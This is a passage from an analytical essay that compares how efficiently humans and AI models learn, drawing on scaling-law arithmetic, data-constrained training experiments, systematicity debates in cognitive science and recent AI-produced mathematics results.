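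The figure of 4,700 is very rough. Nobody knows how many parameters a synapse is worth, and the count includes the parts of the brain that a driver uses for other things. Some vision networks also reuse one set of parameters across the whole image, whereas the brain needs separate connections for each part of the visual field. The author thinks correcting for this would make little difference, because early visual areas contain only a few percent of the brain's synapses.

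A bigger weakness is that experiments don't have to run on the car's computer. A company could train an enormous network in a data centre, give it 30 hours of practice in a simulator and see how well it drove there. So although the car's small computer may explain why the software on the road needs so much data, it can't explain why nobody has shown a large network learning to drive from a teenager's amount of practice. Cost might explain that, and the author expects human-like learning to need more computation as well as more memory.

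Byrnes had anticipated both replies, that the network would be too big for a car and that the training would cost too much. He rejected both and offered to explain why if it mattered to the discussion. Elsewhere in the discussion he granted that the size explanation "hangs together", since a brain that was simply a gigantic language model might well learn from fewer examples. He doesn't believe it, because he thinks brains differ from such models in how they learn and how their circuits are arranged. Even if those differences are real, they may not explain why a teenager learns to drive so fast.

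Byrnes guesses that human-level AI will need about as much hardware as one gaming graphics card, even for training. If so, a car's computer isn't the main obstacle. The essay gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That version would need more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's computer. Two years of nonstop driving is about 17,500 hours, nearly 600 times what the teenager spends at the wheel but less than a fifth of the time she has been awake. If such a system worked, it would greatly strengthen the case that human intelligence is more of the same, though it still wouldn't pass Byrnes's test, which allows 30 hours.

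## Why do people need so little language?

By age 12, a child has heard roughly 100 million words. BabyLM, a yearly competition in data-efficient language modelling, limits entrants to the same amount of text. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel estimated that people hear and see about 2,000 words an hour, or some 200 million tokens from birth to adulthood. He estimated that frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens and called the difference "close to a million fold".

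The human estimate is about right given its assumptions, since 16 waking hours a day for 18 years at 2,000 words an hour comes to 210 million words. The millionfold ratio is a little high. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times 200 million and a hundred trillion is 500,000 times, so a millionfold gap would require a model trained on 200 trillion. Developers of recent open models have reported using between 15 and 40 trillion, or 75,000 to 200,000 times what a person hears. On the other hand, recordings of children under four pick up only a few million adult words a year, so a 12-year-old may have heard tens of millions rather than 100 million, and the gap remains large after all these corrections.

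However, the ratio compares learners who end up knowing different things. A frontier model's training data teaches it law, medicine, programming and dozens of languages, and no teenager knows all that. Developers also have little reason to economise on data because, as Patel's own essay points out, a company can spread the cost of wasteful training over billions of conversations. As with Waymo's miles, the amount of data developers use is not the amount a model needs.

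### What a bigger model would save

Advocates of the quantitative explanation can answer, as with cars, that larger networks need less data. Patel counts 100 trillion synapses in the brain and guesses that frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters, so a model as big as a brain might need far less text. A scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size and amount of training data, can be used to estimate how much less.

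The best-known scaling law comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They fitted it to more than 400 training runs and used their results to build a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

- L is the loss on text the model has not seen, or its average surprise per token, here with natural logarithms instead of base 2.
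- N is the number of parameters.
- D is the number of training tokens, each of which the model reads once.
- E is a floor that no model can get below, because text is partly unpredictable.
- A/N^α is the extra error that comes from having too few parameters. A sets its scale, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows.
- B/D^β is the extra error that comes from having too little data, with B and β playing the same roles.

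The published constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points by reading the colours of dots on a chart, and found that the formula didn't fit them well. Hoffmann's team had rounded the constants too much, and their fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected formula is

$$L(N,D) = 1.817 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

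Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a model that is 1% larger must make do with about 1% less data. The larger size removes α% of the size term, and the lost data adds β% to the data term. At the best split, the compute-optimal one, these two changes cancel out:

$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The size term is therefore β/α times the data term. Now suppose that the model becomes infinitely large, so that its size term disappears. To end up with the same loss as before, it can let its data term grow until it fills the space the size term has left. If D′ is the smaller amount of data that it now needs, then

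$$\frac{B}{D'^{\beta}} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)\frac{B}{D^{\beta}} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This comes to 8.5 with the original constants and 7.1 with the corrected ones. Patel put it at about 10 and concluded that parameters alone can't explain a gap of thousands or millions, and that people must be "on a different scaling curve altogether".

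His calculation assumes a compute-optimal model, though, and many models are far from that. Chinchilla read 20 tokens per parameter. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, note that developers who want a small model that is cheap to run may use 2,000. A model like that makes up for its size with extra data, so a larger one could save much more. If a model has trained on k times the optimal amount for its size, the saving becomes

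$$\left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\,k^{\beta}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The table shows this calculation for three sets of constants. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) obtained the third set in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* by fitting the formula to a different collection of web text and assuming that α and β were equal.

| Constants | Optimal data | 20 times optimal | 100 times optimal |
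|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 8.5 | 46 | 144 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 7.1 | 49 | 179 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 7.1 | 47 | 167 |

So Patel's factor of 10 is too low for many models in use, though it is closer for the largest ones. If a frontier model has 5 trillion parameters, its optimal amount of data is about 100 trillion tokens, which is within the range he gives. In the most favourable case in the table, an infinitely large model that needed 84 billion tokens could in principle replace a small one trained on 15 trillion, which is 100 times the small model's optimum. Even 84 billion tokens is about 420 times what a person takes in.

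With the corrected constants, the formula also predicts that an infinitely large model trained on only 200 million tokens would have a loss of about 3.7, compared with about 2.0 for Chinchilla. An ordinary compute-optimal model reaches 3.7 with around 55 million parameters, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size. If the formula holds at this extreme, making today's models bigger would still leave them far short of a person's command of language if they were trained on only as much language as a person encounters.

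### How far to trust the formula

The formula may well not hold at this extreme. Hoffmann's models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and were trained on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens. If each synapse counts as a parameter, a brain with 100 trillion synapses that learned from 200 million tokens would have two tokens for every million parameters. The lowest ratios in Hoffmann's data were about 200,000 times higher, at a little under 0.4 tokens per parameter, and the formula already failed there. Five of those runs had such high losses, for reasons nobody has explained, that Besiroglu and colleagues left them out of their main fit.

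The law has held up within its range. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) varied the analysis and confirmed the original advice about how to divide a budget between size and data. But that advice is for balanced models, and a brain would be an extremely unbalanced one. The formula also adds separate terms for size and data, so under it, making a model bigger shrinks only the size term and doesn't help the model learn more from each token. *Skaling* (2026) tested a version in which size and data interact, and it generally predicted runs outside the fitted range better than the additive law did. If the interaction continued far enough, great size could be worth more than a factor of 7, though no experiment has come close to testing this.

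Measuring only how much data a larger model saves can also understate the benefit of size. A small model's loss cannot fall below E + A/N^α, and with the corrected constants a model of a billion parameters could never match Chinchilla, however much data it was trained on. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) likewise finds that small models cannot gain some of the advantage of large ones even with unlimited data. Larger models also need fewer examples in reinforcement learning. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found this in models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters learning mathematics, but the improvement slowed markedly beyond 32 billion.

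Loss is also a poor measure of what people learn. In 2022, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that language models were already better than people at guessing the next token. By that measure a well-read adult is worse than a fairly modest model, though the adult may reason better. A small drop in loss could also, in principle, make a model much faster at learning new tasks, so greater size could help later learning more than a sevenfold saving in pretraining data suggests.

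### Training on a childhood's worth of text

A more direct approach is to train a model on about as much text as a person gets and see how much it can learn. Kim and colleagues did this with no limit on computation, using 200 million tokens of web text, which happens to equal Patel's estimate for a human childhood.

The obvious way to use extra computation is to train on the same text again. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual result: the first repeat helps almost as much as new text, the next somewhat less, and eventually further repeats add almost nothing. In Kim's experiments, too many repeats made the model worse, because it began to memorise its training text. Making the model bigger had the same effect, and with standard settings, one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

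The team then greatly increased the weight decay, a steady pull on every parameter towards zero that discourages memorising. The best setting for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. With this change, bigger models were better again, and the loss followed a smooth curve:

$$L = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43$$

where N is now in billions of parameters. The exponent of 1.02 is three times Hoffmann's 0.34. Extra size therefore helps much faster when the training suits scarce data, but the benefit also runs out sooner. At 1.4 billion parameters, the formula puts the loss within 0.04 of its limit.

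Training several models separately and averaging their predictions lowered the loss further. Kim and colleagues measured the data saving as the amount the standard method would have needed for the same result, divided by the amount they used. In March 2026 the research company Q Labs reported a larger saving in *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026), an open contest to get the lowest loss from 100 million tokens with few limits on computation. *q0* (Mandal, Berman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company's researchers went further in June.

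| Method | Tokens | Times less data |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, one model with heavy weight decay | 200 million | 2.1 |
| The same, five models averaged | 200 million | 3.75 |
| The same, extrapolated to unlimited size and number of models | 200 million | 5.2 |
| Q Labs, March, 18 billion parameters across several models | 100 million | 10 |
| Mandal and colleagues, June | 100 million | 12.9 |

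The two groups used different baselines, so the last two rows are not strictly comparable with the others. Multiplying these savings by the factor of 7 from the Chinchilla law would also be wrong, because most already include the benefit of larger or more numerous models.

Mandal and colleagues got their extra savings by combining many copies of a model saved during one training run. The learning rate, which sets how big each correction is, rises and falls in cycles that each cover the text twice, and the program saves a copy after every cycle. After a few cycles, each new copy also learns to match the probabilities that the previous copy assigned, which contain more information than the correct token alone. At the end, the program weights each copy by how much it improves the combined prediction on text that none of them trained on. The copies with the most weight were often ones that corrected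 the others' mistakes rather than the ones that predicted best individually.

In the largest version, five runs of 96 cycles each went through the text 960 times in total, or 96 billion tokens. That is nearly 500 times as much language as a person encounters by adulthood. Byrnes's objection to counting only new experience applies here too. A company that has run out of text can easily reuse what it has, but a child hears most sentences once. These experiments therefore show that computation can replace a good deal of data, but they tell us less about how a child learns language without 960 repetitions.

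The resulting models also didn't know very much. On ARC-Easy, a set of simple school science questions unrelated to Chollet's puzzles, the best version got 49% right, where guessing would get about 25%. On another set of science questions it got 81%. Measured by average accuracy on three tests, the improvement over ordinary training was equivalent to having 16 times as much data, but the models were still well short of an educated 12-year-old.

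### A saving that stays the same size

Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens to see whether the savings would last. For each method they fitted the loss to a curve of the form E + A/D^α, where α now describes data instead of parameters. The exponents were almost the same, between 0.23 and 0.24, and so were the floors. When two methods share both, the better one saves the same proportion of data at every scale:

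$$\frac{D_1}{D_2} = \left(\frac{A_1}{A_2}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

Here 1 stands for the standard method and 2 for the better one. With an exponent of 0.235, using about five times less data requires the avoidable part of the loss to fall to about two-thirds of its original level. Using 50,000 times less requires it to fall to about a thirteenth. Each further cut in the avoidable loss multiplies the data saved, so savings can add up faster than they seem to. But Slowrun contestants are already working hard for small cuts. Between late February and late April their best loss fell from 3.40 to 3.00, according to Q Labs, and by the end an entry needed 32 high-end processors for 68 hours.

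Patel's phrase about a different scaling curve could mean that people have either a much smaller A or a larger exponent. A larger exponent would be stronger evidence for a different way of learning, because people would pull further ahead of models as both got more data. Nobody has measured either number for people, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since researchers can't raise the same child several times on different amounts of speech.

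BabyLM comes closer to testing what children learn, because it scores models on grammar and understanding as well as on prediction. In its first round, in 2023, the organisers reported that the winning entries, trained on at most 100 million words, outperformed models trained on trillions. A network can therefore learn much of English grammar from far less data than a frontier model uses, so comparing a child's data with all of a frontier model's exaggerates the gap for grammar. Knowledge of the world was harder to learn. In the 2024 round, even the best entries did only modestly better than chance on simple questions about physical and social situations. The organisers also found that scores rose strongly with computation. Many entrants tried to imitate a child's progress by putting easier text first, but this made little difference.

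### Seeing, hearing and touching

Children might do better on such questions because they see and handle the things that words describe. A model that learns only from text has to work out what a zebra is from other words, whereas a child at the zoo already knows what animals and stripes are and only has to learn the name. On this view, the child's 100 million words name things the child knows from a much larger body of experience.

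How much larger depends heavily on the unit. Patel estimates that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood if sensory input is counted, which is still well below what a frontier model is trained on. LeCun, in his 2024 lecture slides, counted bytes and got the opposite result. He assumed that 2 million fibres in the optic nerves each carry 10 bytes a second. A four-year-old who had been awake for 16,000 hours would have received about 1.15 million gigabytes, more than 50 times the 20,000 gigabytes of text in a corpus of 10 trillion tokens.

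That rate is probably too high. Measurements on guinea pigs suggest that a fibre carries about 10 bits a second, an eighth of LeCun's figure, and a person's two eyes see much the same scene. With these corrections, a 12-year-old has received about 300,000 gigabytes through the eyes, only about four times the roughly 80,000 gigabytes that 40 trillion tokens of text take up. Much of what the eyes send is also repetitive, such as the sight of the same bedroom wall every morning.

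In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues tested whether a network could learn words from this kind of experience. They used 61 hours of video and speech from a camera that one child wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. A fairly generic network learned to match many everyday words to the things they named, including some new examples that looked different from those in the video. It had no built-in knowledge of language, so at least this part of learning words doesn't seem to require any. But matching words to pictures is much simpler than following a sentence, which most two-year-olds can do. When BabyLM let entrants add images to their text in 2024, none of them beat the organisers' baseline models. Seeing may well help children learn language, but engineers haven't yet found a way to make pictures help models much.

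Patel's best reply to the sensory argument is that people who are blind or deaf have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Byrnes makes the same argument, and recalls that more than 99% of the data reaching the brain is visual. If he is right, someone blind from birth receives less than 1% of the usual data and still learns to reason, talk and hold a job. Most sensory data therefore can't be necessary for general ability.

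People may still need some sensory experience. A blind child learns about objects by touching them and about distance by moving around, so vision may simply duplicate what other senses can teach. Even a hundredth of 300,000 gigabytes is 3,000 gigabytes, or about a twenty-seventh of the text corpus, which is a far smaller gap than the one in words. Patel gives no source for his claims about blind and deaf people. He says that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far less than 200 million tokens, but a deaf child whose parents sign fluently is surrounded by a full language from birth. Deaf children who have no language they can perceive in their early years often have lasting trouble with grammar. This suggests that getting some usable language early enough matters more than the amount of input.

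### Learning from the prompt

All these counts compare a person's childhood with a model's pretraining. An adult who picks up a new card game or a programming language builds on everything they learned before. The equivalent for a model is in-context learning, which can require very little data. A current model can often use an unfamiliar programming tool after reading its instructions once, or follow a new notation after seeing one example.

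For its 2024 report on Gemini 1.5, Google gave the model a prompt containing a grammar book and other written materials for Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had learned from the same materials. Both learners started with extensive knowledge of other languages, and neither needed trillions of tokens of Kalamang. GPT-6 Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 is further evidence that a well-trained model can learn some new tasks from no more examples than a person needs. These results favour the inherited-knowledge explanation, because the fast learning came only after long preparation.

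Patel finds the same gap in another kind of later learning. To make a model reliably good at something like legal drafting, a company hires hundreds of specialists to write examples and marking schemes. He points out that an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language. The model may also attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times during reinforcement learning, whereas a student might do a textbook exercise once or twice.

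Both observations can be right, because a model keeps what it learns from a prompt only as long as the prompt lasts. A lasting skill requires changing the model's parameters, and the current method of doing that uses many examples. A person who learns something on Monday generally still knows it on Friday, without thousands of repetitions. If the remaining difference is in how a few experiences become permanent, it concerns the learning rule, and it isn't obvious that more parameters or a longer prompt would remove it.

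In-context learning also can't explain how children learn their first language, since they don't start with a pretrained model. The only earlier source of knowledge is evolution, but Patel objects that the human genome is about 3 gigabytes, while the parameters of a frontier model take up terabytes.

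## Does abstract reasoning need a special structure?

The human genome is too small to store what a frontier model knows, but it could still specify how a brain builds thoughts. The philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that minds build thoughts from structured symbols, which neural networks don't necessarily have. If they were right, abstract reasoning would be a good place to look for a difference in design between human and AI intelligence.

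### "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John"

Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property systematicity. People's knowledge of their own language is systematic too, unlike that of a tourist with a phrasebook, who may be able to ask for the station and nothing else.

Structured symbols would explain this. Suppose a mind stores the first thought as loves(John, Mary), with one symbol for the relation, one for each person, and a place for each name. To form the thought, it needs those symbols and a rule that lets a name go in either place, and these are also enough to form loves(Mary, John). Inference works the same way. Replacing the first name with "someone" gives "someone loves Mary", and the same step works for any other pair of names.

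A neural network represents a thought as a pattern of activity across many units. The pattern for "John loves Mary" doesn't have to contain a part that stands for John and also appears in the pattern for "Mary loves John". Engineers can train a network to handle both sentences or only one. So the fact that a mind is a network doesn't explain why people who can think one of these thoughts can always think the other.

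Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, illustrate this with a language of only four sentences. A mind could store the sentences as a list, which would work perfectly and might even be the most efficient method, but the list wouldn't explain why every speaker knows all four sentences rather than just three. In their view, a network meets the challenge only if it behaves systematically and something about the network explains why.

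Symbols explain systematicity only with an extra assumption, since a symbolic system could have a rule that allows only John in the first position. Goodale and Mascarenhas accept this but point out that such a rule would complicate the system and need its own justification.

*From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) presents Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument as a dilemma. If networks can't reproduce systematic thought, they are poor models of the mind. If they can, but only by building symbols out of their units, then the symbols explain the thinking and the network merely implements them. This makes the argument hard to refute by experiment, but also weaker as evidence of a special human design. A network that acquired symbols through training would fit Fodor and Pylyshyn's account of thought without needing a new architecture.

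### Two answers from 1990 and 1998

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky defended neural networks but agreed that systematicity needed explaining. His solution, which he published in full in 1990, was to give each person and each role its own list of numbers, or vector, and to multiply them together. Let **j** and **m** stand for John and Mary, **a** for the role of the one who loves and **p** for the role of the one who is loved. Then "John loves Mary" is

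$$T = \mathbf{j}\,\mathbf{a}^{\top} + \mathbf{m}\,\mathbf{p}^{\top}$$

If **a** is (1, 0) and **p** is (0, 1), T is a grid with John's numbers in the first column and Mary's in the second. Other role vectors spread both people across the whole grid, so that no single unit stands for John. As long as the role vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, multiplying by a role still recovers who fills it:

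$$T\mathbf{a} = \mathbf{j}\,(\mathbf{a}^{\top}\mathbf{a}) + \mathbf{m}\,(\mathbf{p}^{\top}\mathbf{a}) = \mathbf{j}$$

Exchanging **j** and **m** gives "Mary loves John". A network can therefore represent a structured thought, but Smolensky had to design the structure himself. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), a study of language models, accepts that networks can behave systematically but predicts that they will have some trouble doing so, because systematic behavior isn't straightforward for them.

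Gary Marcus made the argument easier to test in 1998. He used the simplest possible rule, which is to copy the input. Suppose a network learns to copy four-digit binary numbers but sees only even ones, so the last digit is always 0. A simple network corrects its errors by changing the weight from input digit j to output digit i by

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\,(t_i - y_i)\,x_j$$

where x is the input, t is the correct output, y is the network's output and η sets the size of the correction. The last input digit is always 0, so the weights from it never change. Meanwhile the unit for the last output digit learns to answer 0 every time. Given 1111, the network will probably answer 1110, whereas most people would answer 1111.

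Both answers fit the examples, since the rule could have been to copy three digits and write a 0. People evidently prefer the simpler rule, a prior they may have inherited or learned. Marcus's example applies only partly to transformers, because they use the same parameters at every position in the input. He predicted more broadly that networks would fail when they had to apply a rule outside the range of their training.

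### Changing the training and keeping the network

In 2018 Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni turned the argument into a test called SCAN, in which a network translates commands such as "walk twice" into actions. In one version, the network learns many combinations of other verbs but sees "jump" only on its own, and must then carry out commands such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice". A person who knew the other words would find this easy. Networks failed badly, and even a standard transformer that Lake and Baroni trained for their later work got 99% of these commands wrong.

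That later work, *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023), kept the transformer and changed its training. The network was trained on a long series of tiny invented languages, each with its own random rules, instead of one set of commands. Every input contained some worked examples from one language and a new instruction to interpret. Because the meanings kept changing, memorising them didn't help, and the network had to learn how to work out meanings from examples and combine them. Its parameters stayed fixed during the test, so anything it learned about a new language was through in-context learning.

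Lake and Baroni gave one such language to 25 people. Four words named colours, for example "dax" for red, "wif" for green and "lug" for blue. Three others were operations:

- "Fep" repeated the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" meant red, red, red.
- "Blicket" put the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it, so "wif blicket dax" meant green, red, green.
- "Kiki" swapped what came before it with what came after, so "dax kiki lug" meant blue, red.

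People saw 14 examples, which stayed on the screen, and then interpreted ten new instructions by arranging coloured circles. The examples showed the fourth colour word, "zup", only by itself. One of the hardest instructions was "zup blicket wif kiki dax fep", which means three red circles, then a zup circle, a green circle and another zup circle.

| | People | Network |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that followed the rules exactly | 80.7% | 82.4% |
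| The same, when the answer was longer than any example | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Errors that gave one colour for each word | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Errors with "kiki" that kept the words' original order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

Someone who knew that an answer had two circles and guessed their colours from the six available would be right 2.8% of the time. People had therefore learned most of the system from very few examples, and their mistakes had a pattern. Another 29 people guessed what unknown instructions meant without seeing any examples. Of these, 17 gave answers that fitted three simple assumptions: each word stands for one circle, the circles follow the order of the words, and different instructions have different meanings.

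Lake and Baroni deliberately trained the network on some wrong answers of the kinds people give, at about the human rate, so the close match in accuracy is less impressive than it looks. A more informative result is that their most successful network got everything right when they took its best answer instead of a random sample. The comparison with people also doesn't show that people think as the network does, because a program with explicit rules and the same human biases predicted people's answers equally well.

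The clearest evidence that training matters comes from SCAN, where a simple version of Lake and Baroni's method cut the error rate on the "jump" test from 99% to 0.2% with the same basic architecture. Much of the failure that people had blamed on the architecture was therefore due to the training. But the network still got every item wrong on another part of SCAN, which required longer action sequences than it had seen in training.

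### Does that answer Fodor and Pylyshyn?

Lake and Baroni say it does. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that nothing in the training method guarantees or explains systematic behaviour. They also tested the network that had scored 100% and found it wasn't consistently systematic.

They wrote 100 new instructions in the same language and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The network got 51 of the instructions right under every assignment and 25 wrong under all of them. It sometimes failed on instructions very similar to ones it got right. For example, it could interpret an instruction that used the new colour word in three places, but when a familiar word replaced the first of these, it gave the intended answer only 46% of the time. Its success rate on that altered instruction was 62% when green was the new colour and 16% when yellow was.

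The network also struggled when the rules changed slightly. In training, every operation produced between two and eight circles. Goodale and Mascarenhas found that the network couldn't learn a word that meant "repeat nine times", or one that meant "repeat once", which is the copying rule from Marcus's example. They then trained a new network without any operations that produced four circles. It couldn't reliably learn "repeat four times", although its training included shorter and longer outputs.

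These results fit Marcus's prediction well, but Goodale and Mascarenhas didn't test people on the new instructions, and people had got about a fifth of the original ones wrong. They expect people to do much better than the network, which is hard to doubt for "repeat four times" but needs testing for the long instructions. They also conclude that current networks with generic architectures don't behave systematically. That goes well beyond evidence from one small network trained on a single kind of puzzle, since a large language model's training data includes copying and counting in many forms. They point out that GPT-4 scored only 58% on Lake and Baroni's task, but much newer models have learned the unfamiliar rules of ARC-AGI-3.

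*Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) argues that a training method would contradict the 1988 argument if it reliably produced networks that combine ideas systematically. A single such network wouldn't, because Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that someone could build one. Lake and Baroni's method doesn't yet meet this standard, since their perfect score came from the best of ten training runs and didn't extend to slightly different rules.

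The question of human design depends more on where people's systematicity comes from. Lake and Baroni suggest that children may acquire some of it through practice, since they get better at combining ideas between infancy and preschool and become faster at learning words. The researchers acknowledge, however, that no child practises on thousands of artificial languages. The adults in their experiment hadn't either, but they had used a real language for decades, with words like "twice" and "after" that work much as "fep" and "kiki" do. The experiment can't show whether their systematicity came from this experience, from a symbolic structure that people are born with, or from both.

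### Sutskever's argument from mathematics

Sutskever suspects that the human advantage lies in how people learn. He told Patel in November 2025 that evolution may well explain why people see and move so well, since their ancestors needed these abilities for hundreds of millions of years. He remembers that at five he could recognise cars well enough to drive, although five-year-olds spend most of their time at home and see little variety. But he argues that mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them, so if people still learn them quickly and reliably, they probably "just have better machine learning, period".

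Patel said that models were already better than the average person at mathematics and coding, but that this was different from being better at learning. Sutskever said that models do well on tests but disappoint in practice. For example, a coding model may introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second. To explain this, he compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for only 100 hours and also does well. Both men expected the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first.

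Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours. Sutskever answered only that such students have "it", which could mean a better learning rule, years of related experience or some inherited aptitude. Both students have human brains. If one really needs a hundredth of the other's practice, learners with the same basic architecture can differ a hundredfold in efficiency, so a large difference in efficiency between people and models isn't by itself evidence of a different architecture.

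It is also easy to exaggerate how quickly people learn mathematics. An hour of mathematics on each of 180 school days a year for 12 years comes to 2,160 hours, or 72 times a learner driver's 30 hours. A pupil who does 20 exercises an hour will have done about 43,000 by the end, yet many adults still have trouble with fractions. But a current model trains on far more mathematics than any pupil sees, so the comparison still favours people.

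Culture also helps people reason abstractly. A child learns in a few weeks to multiply with a place-value notation that took people thousands of years to develop, and a teacher chooses the exercises and corrects mistakes. People can therefore learn mathematics they could never have invented. Their advantage over models is harder to explain this way, because models train on the same textbooks and many more. Culture could account for that advantage only if models lack some important part of it, such as a teacher who notices what a pupil has misunderstood.

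The best reply to Sutskever is that people reuse old abilities for new purposes. Babies and many animals can tell roughly which of two groups is larger, and people imagine numbers along a line. Reading uses parts of the visual system that evolved to recognise other things. A programmer tracking which function calls which may be using abilities that once helped people track who owed what to whom. These abilities could give a beginner a considerable head start.

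But reused abilities would have to be very flexible to help with imaginary numbers, which resemble nothing our ancestors had to count. The more subjects a reused ability has to help with, the more it resembles the general learning method Sutskever has in mind. So his argument makes it unlikely that people rely on a separate inherited prior for each skill. It doesn't rule out a few broad priors, such as a preference for simple rules or a readiness to let one thing stand for another. It also doesn't show that current AI lacks the right learning method, since networks might acquire such priors from varied training, as Gwern expects.

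### Machines that do research mathematics

If abstract reasoning required an architecture that current AI lacks, models should struggle with advanced mathematics no matter how much they are trained. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems from Epoch AI, the best model scored about 5% in July 2025. In September 2026, the technology site QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the set.

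Models have also solved problems that had no known answer. Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on a square grid were essentially the best possible. OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a family of better arrangements, and outside mathematicians checked the proof. The company described the model as a general-purpose reasoning model with no special training in mathematics.

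On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant. On average, each took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time.

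Verification has been slower. The most reliable check is a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every step. About 42% of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in one that the other two depended on. It also revised another fourteen, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

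A person still has to check that a Lean proof proves the intended statement. In September OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the solution's Lean proof doesn't match the written one, though Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem. Two mathematicians who had been working on the problem alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, which the company denies.

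The strongest confirmation so far concerns Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. OpenAI announced in late October that its model had proved the theory mathematically sound. Five outside physicists assessed the proof at OpenAI's request and accepted it on 10 November, after checking that about a million lines of Lean code corresponded to the problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that the physicists don't claim to fully understand the model's 1,147-page written proof, which remains unpublished.

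Some of the October manuscripts are probably wrong, but enough results have survived checking to refute the claim that such models can't do advanced reasoning. OpenAI hasn't disclosed its newest model's architecture. If the model is a transformer like its predecessors, advanced mathematics doesn't require an architecture with built-in symbols.

Abstract reasoning may still require symbols somewhere. A reasoning model writes out its steps and can read them back, so the text supplies separate, reusable symbols that the network itself may lack. People do something similar when they work through a proof on paper. Fodor and Pylyshyn's account of thought could therefore be partly right that reasoning needs symbols, but wrong about where they have to be. The proofs alone can't show whether the network has symbols of its own, because a network that had formed them internally might write the same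 proofs.

The results also don't show that models learn mathematics as people do. OpenAI's figure of three hours of ChatGPT Pro time covers only the computing power used for an average result, not the model's earlier practice. OpenAI's model could be a vastly better version of Sutskever's first student. Mathematics suits that kind of practice because a computer can check and score a proof without a human teacher.

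Nobody outside OpenAI can yet say how far the model's work departed from its training. Sutherland wants the company to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve, which would help show whether it fails mainly where there is no existing method to adapt. Several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the problems itself, because the questions were so specialised or went against what experts believed. That would weaken Roitblat's objection that people frame the problems, but OpenAI didn't answer a question about whether the model had posed any.

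Some of the confirmed work clearly built on human ideas. After OpenAI published ten mathematical results in August 2026, experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting used recent ideas from other mathematicians without properly citing them. The Yang–Mills proof extends methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. Human mathematicians also build on earlier work, so this doesn't diminish the achievement. But Witten knows of no comparable groundwork for the second half of the problem, showing that the theory predicts no massless particles, and he guesses that a solution is "pretty far off". If a model found one soon, that would be much better evidence that it can reason well without a human method to extend.

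## Did evolution redesign the brain or enlarge it?

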